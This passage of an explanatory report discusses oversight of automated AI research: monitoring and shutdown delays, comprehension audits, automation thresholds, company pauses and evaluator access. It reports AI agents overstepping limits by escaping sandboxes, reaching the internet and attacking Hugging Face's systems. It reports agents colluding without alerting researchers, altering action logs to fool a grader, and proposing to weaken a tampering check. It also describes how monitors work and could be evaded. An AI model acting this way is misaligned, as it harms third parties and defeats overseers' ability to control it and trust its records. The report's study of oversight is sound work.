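| | Hugging Face incident | 20 September incident |
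|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | An internal team, in late May; Hugging Face itself noticed the attack on its systems | OpenAI's monitoring |
| From breach to alert | About eight days (11 to 19 July) | Within 15 minutes |
| First human response | In June, on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation | A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued |
| From alert to stop | About a day for the evaluation; up to ten days for every version of the model family | About two and a half hours after the reviewer's acknowledgement |

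OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, yet the agent carried on for hours. Detecting a problem is useful only if it leads to action, and the automatic shutdown may have made people slower to act because they had reason to think the system would deal with the problem.

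The agent did little damage, since it mostly asked the chatbot for help with its task. But OpenAI had already strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were not enough. The company then paused most work with its strongest models.

### How long people have to decide

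OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already set two 30-minute deadlines, one for raising an alert and one for clearing a serious alert or pausing the activity. If the second deadline applied to the September alert, staff missed that deadline by about two hours.

Most of the monitoring happens before any person is involved. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a small chunk of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. People see only the cases that remain after this screening. For Astra, the system covers all work with tools as well as training and evaluations. OpenAI estimates the overhead at 20%, so a developer spending $100 million to run such agents would spend roughly another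 $20 million on monitoring them.

Staff time is probably scarcer than computing, however. Suppose a company had 30,000 agents at work, about as many as Anthropic runs on its main internal platform. If each agent caused one false alarm a month, staff would receive 1,000 a day. At half an hour per alarm, clearing them would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working full shifts. With too few people, reading alerts would become the bottleneck that reading code had been, and staff would start to clear alerts after a glance, much as the engineer approved forty changes a morning from their summaries.

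People are also the slowest part of a shutdown. OpenAI's control room needs only 35 seconds to carry out a shutdown, but somebody has to order it first. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human order.

Stopping a run is one part of AI research that could be safer without a person making the decision. If a system stops a run by mistake, the developer loses some time and computing and can start again. A person can examine the evidence while the agent is stopped, and restarting it then requires human approval. In July, OpenAI described a milder version, a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false. But the user wants the task finished, so for dangerous work it would be better for somebody else to make that decision.

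Events in September showed that an automatic stop can fail too. Developers would need to test the mechanism regularly and tell staff to stop a run manually whenever they are unsure.

All of this also depends on the monitors seeing what agents actually do. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, that found a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. In July, some agents tried to alter records of their actions, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader, and there was little evidence that they were trying to fool people. Agents that set out to deceive the monitors would be a harder test.

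### Watching and understanding

A monitor doesn't need to understand an agent's research to detect that the agent contacted a forbidden server. It is much harder to tell from the agent's actions whether the research is any good. The agent that proposed checking only one attempt in ten for tampering broke no rule, entered no forbidden system and asked for approval. A monitor looking for dangerous actions would have had nothing to report, and someone had to know why the check was there to see the problem.

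The knowledge needed to supervise work tends to come from doing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading the code and finding errors, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The participants were learning something new, so the results may apply less to experts. But every expert in AI research will have to learn methods that don't exist yet, and may learn them with AI doing most of the work.

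Research managers have always supervised work they don't do. A laboratory head who hasn't written code for years can rely on the people under her to understand their own parts of the work, and can ask them about it. If an AI system did the work and the person who approved it read only a summary, there might be nobody to ask except the AI.

The measures that companies publish don't show whether people can still supervise work they no longer do. Anthropic says its staff have steadily become less likely to correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it partway through a task. This may be because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people notice fewer of them. A Claude model also judges whether each session succeeded, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's definition of work that AI "leads" doesn't require the person who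 approves the work to understand it.

### Examining the people

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing understanding directly through a *comprehension audit*, in which an outside auditor chooses a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it. The research might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Even if the work involved hundreds of agents, whoever directed it and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

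The audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The auditors first study the code, the experiments and the records of who decided what. They then call the researchers to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to learn the material from scratch. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must show that they understood the work when they approved it.

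No one person has to know everything, but at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Together, they need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they made their decisions, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. This makes the test fair, but it leaves out some of what people would most like to know.

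Suppose an auditor chose to review the change to the tampering check. The auditor would ask the engineer why the training run had checked every attempt, and how the small trial could have distinguished a model that had become better at programming from one that had learned to cheat. An engineer who had approved the change after reading only its summary would struggle to answer, and would probably fail on such a central point.

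After a failure, the company would have to stop developing that piece of work and stop using or releasing anything that depended on it, including internally, until the people responsible had made up the gap. For a less important gap, the auditors could give a conditional pass with a deadline. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw releases that relied on its work. Individual researchers would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

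The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail and auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If one in 20 would fail, the same 17 audits have only about a 58% chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99%. So a modest programme could reveal that a company no longer understood much of its own research, but could easily miss a single project that nobody understood. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing projects that people had spent unusually little time reviewing.

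These figures assume that auditors always recognise a failure. To do that, they would need to know nearly as much as the researchers, and few outsiders do. Auditors might also depend on the company for access or income, which is a reason to have someone other than the company choose them. And a researcher could explain an experiment well and still be wrong about it.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer, and Bodkin and colleagues want to begin with a trial that has no power to stop work. Examiners already test nuclear reactor operators and pilots in comparable ways, but people understand the principles behind reactors and aircraft much better than those behind AI models.

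I think the audits would mainly slow companies down. A team that must be able to explain its work can't accept results much faster than its members can understand them. Supporters would see this as an advantage, because the limit would adjust by itself. If better tools helped people understand AI's work faster, the work could speed up without anyone changing the rules.

### Whether AI can do the checking

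The alternative is to let AI check the work without requiring that people understand it. The case for this is stronger than it may seem, because AI checking should be compared with how carefully people actually read the work.

Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this automated review would have caught about a third of them. The company's checks at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. But because the analysis included only bugs that those checks missed, it doesn't show how many other bugs Claude would let through if people stopped reading the code.

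Suppose an engineer catches 90% of the faults in the code she reads but has time to read only an eighth of it. She finds about 11% of all the faults. An AI reviewer that reads everything and catches a third of the faults finds 33%. If they miss faults independently of each other, together they find about 41%. The AI reviewer therefore helps even though it misses two-thirds of the faults, because the engineer alone misses almost nine-tenths.

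But if the model that wrote the code and the model that reviews it share a blind spot, the reviewer might catch none of the faults of that kind, leaving only the engineer's 11%. These faults are also the most likely to pass from one model to the next. The agents at OpenAI showed a related weakness by sometimes taking on one another's aims. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but as National Law Review noted, none alerted a researcher. An AI reviewer needs to be independent of the agents it checks and to have a way to reach a person.

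In Anthropic's April experiment, agents looked for ways to have a weak model train a stronger one. The experiment bears on a harder version of the problem, in which the checker is less capable than the system it checks. The human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers, while the agents closed 97%. If, for illustration, those two scores were 60% and 80%, the human researchers' methods would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and the agents' methods would bring it to 79.4%.

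The comparison was not quite equal, because two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, while the agents ran for a combined 800. But the computing cost $18,000, or about $22.50 for each hour an agent ran, so a company could easily afford the extra time. The agents seem to have been very good at searching for a method, although the one they found did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

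Anthropic says that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. But the experiment depended on correct answers to measure the result against, as well as the problem and the rubric that people supplied. Without those answers, nobody could have distinguished a method that closed 97% of the gap from one that only appeared to. Such answers may not exist when people actually have to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

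Developers can partly avoid this difficulty by creating problems whose answers they know. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to instruct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight catches the sabotage. If engineers planted 100 faults and the AI reviewers found 95, the company would know much better how far to trust them. The result would hold only for the kinds of fault the engineers had thought to plant, and a model that could tell planted faults from real ones might treat the two differently.

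People would still have to design such tests, keep the answers away from the models, and decide what to read in the little time they have. If an AI reviewer already handles ordinary bugs well, the engineer who can read an eighth of the code gains little by choosing that eighth at random. She would do better to read the changes to graders, monitors and training data, where a shared blind spot could do the most harm, and she could read all of them if they made up no more than an eighth of the code.

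## Can the point of too much automation be defined and measured?

Any rule that limits automation has to state how much is too much. Supporters of a ban have to identify the work it forbids, and a developer that gives AI systems more autonomy in steps must know when it has reached the next step. A licensing agency has to decide who must apply, and companies that slow down together have to agree on what triggers the slowdown. Only people who oppose special limits do not need a threshold, because they would judge AI research by the harm it does.

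A precise threshold can easily fail to match the danger. Suppose a law required special approval once AI did more than 95% of a company's research tasks. At one company, people do ten tasks a week and AI does 90. The company then has AI run 900 minor extra experiments, which raises AI's share to 99%. It now needs approval, though people still do the same ten tasks, including choosing the goals. Another company lets a model choose the goals but needs no approval, because people still do nine of every hundred tasks.

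The law could instead require approval once people "no longer meaningfully direct" the research. This wording describes the second company much better. But its managers could say they direct the research by reading a monthly summary, and a regulator would struggle to prove them wrong.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for a 2026 study. Bodkin and colleagues, citing the study, report that 14 of the 25 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI. But participants doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion.

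Twenty-five interviews can't establish what the whole field thinks. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the margin of error on 14 out of 25 would be about 19 percentage points either way. The objection is good, but it applies to most safety rules. A speed limit is a crude guide to dangerous driving, but it works because driving faster is usually more dangerous and drivers can't easily change their speed without changing the danger. A measure of automation would be useful if it were linked to danger in the same way.

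### Six candidates

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI does | Routine work passing from people to models | Which tasks steer all the others | An auditor with the company's records, if companies count tasks alike |
| Speed-up of research | How much less time people have to respond | Who directs the work, and progress that nobody can score | Outsiders, roughly, from public models; evaluators with inside access for unreleased ones |
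| Capability tests | Whether a model could do research work | Whether the company lets it, and differences between models that all score near the top | Anyone with access to the model |
| Staff surveys | Changes that researchers notice before they show up in records | Whatever staff misjudge or would rather not report | An outside body that runs the survey itself |
| Degree of human direction | Whether people choose, correct and approve the work | Whether they understand what they approve | An auditor who can read logs and question staff |
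| Configuration of the system | Which models can change which others, and with what permissions | How well a model would use those permissions | An inspector with access to the company's software |

The share of tasks is the easiest of these measures to publish and the easiest to inflate, as the 900 extra experiments show. Measures based on code have the same weakness. In the discussion of Kwa's estimate, a commenter suggested that making code easier to produce may let people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

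Research speed is closer to what people worry about, but "twice as fast" can refer to research methods or to the models themselves. Models improve through both better methods and more computing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if methods and computing each normally supply half the progress, and computing grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times for the speedup in methods.

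Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she guesses that AI must by now be making researchers about ten times as productive. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally.

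On the same assumptions, researchers who became twice as productive would find better methods only 1.4 times as fast, and models would improve only about 1.2 times as fast. A law with a threshold of "twice as productive" would therefore apply far earlier than one with a threshold of "twice the progress", though lawmakers could easily mistake the two for the same rule.

Capability tests are better at ruling out automation than at establishing it. A model that can't complete a day's research task is unlikely to be running a laboratory, but one that completes every task in the test might still be poor at choosing what to study, since most benchmarks concentrate on software engineering. The tests also become uninformative once models score near the top. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests by the summer.

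Human direction is harder to count, because the number of times people correct an agent doesn't show how well they understood its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a more definite scale by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. On its fourth step "the loop is fully closed", and Claude starts most of the agents while people check only the exceptions. Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step, "pushing toward 4". Whether a person or a model started each agent should be in a company's logs, so an auditor could check that more easily than whether Claude "led" a task.

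Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, asks which configurations of an AI system call for stronger safeguards. A regulator taking this approach might ask whether a model can edit the code that trains its successor, start a training run, or alter the tests that decide whether the successor is good enough. If a company gave one system all three permissions, that system could produce and approve its successor without human involvement, even if it rarely did so.

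A test based on permissions would catch the agent that proposed checking only one attempt in ten for tampering. If the agent could make that change itself, it had permission to weaken a safeguard on the model it was helping to train. An inspector could see that without estimating how capable the agent was or how fast research was moving. But a company could keep a human approval step in its software and let that person approve everything without reading it. Permissions are probably the best basis for a legal limit, provided that somebody also checks whether the people giving approval review what they approve.

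### Using several measures together

In work from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Chan and colleagues propose tracking several measures at once. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise the proposal, these include models' performance on research tests, improvements in computing efficiency and the views of staff. Developers would also record how serious each past defect was, how long it went unnoticed, and how much review people and AI had given it.

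This last record would show whether oversight was getting worse, which none of the six measures shows directly. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it would arrive late, since nobody can record a defect before finding it. Bodkin and colleagues add that the metrics have no threshold at which the risk becomes excessive. They present their own comprehension audits as a more definite threshold, since a team either can or can't explain its work.

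More data may not produce agreement on how much automation is too much. The report of CSET's 2025 workshop cautioned that new evidence might not settle disputes between experts who start from different assumptions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also describes significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research ability imply. People will see a doubling in the pace of research as either a temporary gain or the start of an explosion, depending on whether they expect discoveries to keep getting harder. They could still agree on a rule if they all thought the doubled pace left people too little time to check the work.

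### What METR found in Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it is to interpret even a company's own measurements. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

That spring, METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the coarse answer choices given to staff. Its earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

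Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. Even if they were a random sample, as many as 14% of all its researchers might say yes, at the 95% confidence level. If one of those noes was really a missing answer, the company lacks 5% of its evidence, and that person may have hesitated because the answer wasn't a clear no.

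A larger survey would not have addressed METR's other objection, which was about acceleration short of full automation. A model might make all researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them, and a survey about replacement would then be falsely reassuring.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. But METR's own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The tests are the better evidence, because a company that had automated an important field might well keep quiet about it.

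METR wrote two versions of the review, one on the report as it stood on 27 April and one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* keeps the objections to the survey and to the neglect of acceleration. Neither version covers Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's researchers were already using, so the company's assessment no longer described its best model by the time outsiders had checked it.

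### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic then updated its threshold for automated AI research, a policy change listed in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observed that the company had replaced simple statements with more detailed ones.

The threshold is called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra gives its two conditions from the version of the policy that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

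| Date | Source | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| Early November | Anthropic's listing documents | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Models that existed on 15 July had plausibly crossed it already |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
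| Later | Anthropic's updated listing documents, as Rodriguez describes them | Anthropic has crossed it |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported on 3 November that an amended filing contained new text on AI safety. That same week, Cotra quoted the phrase "may imminently meet" from the filing. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the later filing, in which Anthropic based its conclusion on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

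The detailed definition left plenty of room for these different readings. Much depends on which earlier rate of progress is used for comparison. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year just before AI began to help, and 20 points a year during an earlier, faster period. A pace of 30 points a year is twice the recent rate but only one and a half times the earlier one. The threshold uses the fastest sustained rate, so someone has to decide whether the faster period lasted long enough to count as sustained.

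The August statement may also have used a different comparison. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it as comparing the pace of research with what it would be without AI, whereas the threshold compares the pace with the past. Rodriguez reports that METR got a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, research without AI would be about 1.19 times as fast as in the past. AI would then be making research about 1.65 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report 1.65 on the first comparison while being at the threshold on the second.

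1.97 is also less than two, but nobody can measure research speed to within three hundredths, and a company at 1.97 has about as much time to check its models as one at 2.03. A sharp threshold is useful for deciding when a duty begins, but the danger doesn't change suddenly at that point.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the underlying pace of AI progress has doubled. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he estimates from the test scores that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion.

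Both points may be right, so outsiders can't settle the matter. METR says it took the doubling more seriously because of evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full report, so even her judgement relies on the public version. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, but Anthropic decided what to remove.

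McCandlish, the company's co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

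Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism of METR's dependence on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but companies still decide whom to admit, and METR has far less independence than bank examiners are expected to have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on its access, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but disputes Anthropic's reading of its own threshold. ETV Bharat quotes METR's view that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

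Anthropic's later admission carries some weight because the company made it to investors while preparing to sell shares. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a company a reason to disclose risks generously. McCandlish also promised a separate analysis of the company's pace and where it stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that the filing committed Anthropic only to evaluating the implications.

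### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

METR's range for the speed-up in test scores, 1.5 to 2.8, includes Anthropic's threshold of two. A rule could require stronger safeguards unless the developer showed that the speed-up was below two, or only after a regulator showed that it was above two. On this evidence, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards under the first rule but not the second. Lawmakers would therefore need to decide who has the burden of proof, as well as where to set the threshold.

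The right choice depends on what happens when the line is crossed. Anthropic's plan, as Rodriguez describes it, was to have better protection against theft by then and to monitor everything in its AI development. A company that adopts such measures a few months too early wastes some money and computing, so it seems reasonable to require them as soon as crossing is plausible. A long halt or a prison sentence would justify asking for stronger proof.

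Some rules, such as a waiting period, don't require measuring automation. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to combine a waiting period with a cap on the computing power a developer may use for capabilities research. Whoever drafts the cap would still have to define which experiments count as capabilities research. A company might classify an experiment on making models follow instructions as safety work, though the same method could make its next model a better researcher.

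## Do developers keep to their own limits?

Anthropic has told investors that it crossed its threshold for automated research, but under its policy, that leads to stronger safeguards rather than a halt. Before 2026, there was little evidence about whether a developer would actually stop. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, and each decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

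### OpenAI's pauses in August

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume one workload at a time. In early August it saw signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

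On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

The Astra pause is the best evidence that a developer will act on a limit it wrote in advance. As Fortune notes, the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out safeguards. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it formally classed Astra as Critical, though it could have waited for firmer evidence. No regulator forced it to act, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

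But OpenAI continued the work on Astra that already met the stricter rules, and gave priority to moving safety research onto the more secure systems. Read literally, the two-week pause covered only models intended for deployment. This matters for self-improvement because a model meant only for OpenAI's own research would be exempt. By 3 September, according to AFP, the company had begun releasing Astra to selected customers, less than four weeks after it first paused work on the model.

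OpenAI said that before starting its largest run, it would train smaller models, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It lifted its hold on that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Its earlier announcement hadn't said what evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had met its own condition or relaxed it.

### Eleven days in September

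On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI lifted that hold, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI published this account on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed. The reference to internal use suggests that customers could keep using released models throughout the pause.

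OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It tested them by having teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying bug in February but had not released the corrected version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach that keeps frontier training and evaluation offline.

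This was a good use of 11 days, but it suggests that OpenAI resumed too early in August, even if it was sincere about its limits. The company had just spent weeks hardening its research environments and judged them ready. Within a month, a configuration error let an agent out, and a more determined search then found several other ways to escape.

OpenAI now says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that take more effort or that only a stronger model would find. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards,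 but The Straits Times reports that the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes.

### A shelved release and a quieter pause

OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Giving up sales over a fault that customers had not yet encountered counts in the company's favour, but its staff may still be able to use the model to build the next one.

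Anthropic's pause got less attention. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In July it had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The pause may already have been under way when Anthropic made its claim to Axios, in which case anyone comparing the two companies that week would have got the wrong impression.

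| Case | Trigger | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra work | Signs of Critical cyber ability | Work that met the stricter security rules | Varied; much was still paused on 18 August | Moving each workload to more secure systems | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | The same signs, and the Hugging Face attack | Smaller runs and evaluations | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI, which planned to involve outsiders later |
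| OpenAI, wider pause | An agent reached the internet | Apparently, customers' use of released models | 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in new safeguards | OpenAI; METR and Redwood had not verified its fixes to other flaws |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests | Possibly internal use | Past the planned October release | Presumably, passing those tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training | Probably the break-ins disclosed in July | Presumably, lower-risk training | Several weeks | No public test known | Anthropic |

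The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, slightly less than the four weeks a model would take to produce a generation of progress if it met OpenAI's speed test for Critical self-improvement.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had once promised more than any of these pauses delivered, committing in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios reports that the company rolled this back in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0. Under that version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". The company now relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

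Anthropic's reason was that one developer might pause to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the same argument it made in June against stopping alone. Dropping a promise it no longer thought it should keep had some merit, since outsiders might otherwise have relied on it. But Amodei himself says the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic's policy will hardly ever require it to pause.

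The change also makes it harder to say whether Anthropic keeps to its limits, because a company that can rewrite a limit before reaching it never has to break it. Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated research, and OpenAI was revising its framework in August, the same month as its pauses. Some revision is reasonable, because companies wrote the early rules for weaker models. A fairer test would be to compare what a company does with the rule it had a year earlier, and to have the company justify any difference.

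By that test, Anthropic has weakened its promise but held back more than the new policy seems to require. It paused higher-risk training in the summer and delayed pretraining its next model, though the policy, as reported, required neither.

### Speeding up while asking for a slowdown

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, while METR was partway through the assessment in which it found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The Indian Express reports that one of the company's unreleased models finished training in September or October.

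This looks worse than it is, because METR's figure covers a whole year, most of it before the essay, and Anthropic delayed training after the essay. The figure therefore can't show whether the company slowed down in the autumn. It does show that Anthropic was speeding up for months while its leaders were already worried about speed, including after it said in June that the world should have the option of slowing down.

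Anthropic also told the public less than it told its evaluator. In August it wrote publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, which was the figure in its own threshold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the company might be to the threshold, which readers needed to know.

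### What evaluators were promised

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access, but the terms took some negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Reuters found that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

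Under an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

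Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that deep access lets outsiders draw public conclusions from evidence that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. It also argues that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

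OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower assignments.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a test of its monitors, agreed only in outline |
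| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. This seems right. An employee-like evaluator could notice a problem nobody had asked about and follow it up. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, but it would have no obvious way to discover that the main problem was in a different run. Goodfire's work looks closer to consulting than to oversight.

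The publication rules matter as much as access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the group may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. If an engineer said that managers had kept a run going after a serious alert, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. This is much better than silence, but it gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence that would show whether it keeps to its own limits.

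### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had more control over what METR could publish in its acceleration report. They arranged that work before the embedded programme, on terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and the public version kept its main conclusions about risk but left out most of its best evidence.

In the statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, which removed evidence about Anthropic's speed. He said the material could teach other developers to go faster and was commercially sensitive. He called the decision a trade-off, and said he thought Anthropic had got it right but was still weighing it. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so he has a leading part in deciding whether the company complies with its own policy.

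When METR released the report, it had warned that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal." METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might read it differently, but no outsider can now examine it. METR's staff also disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News.

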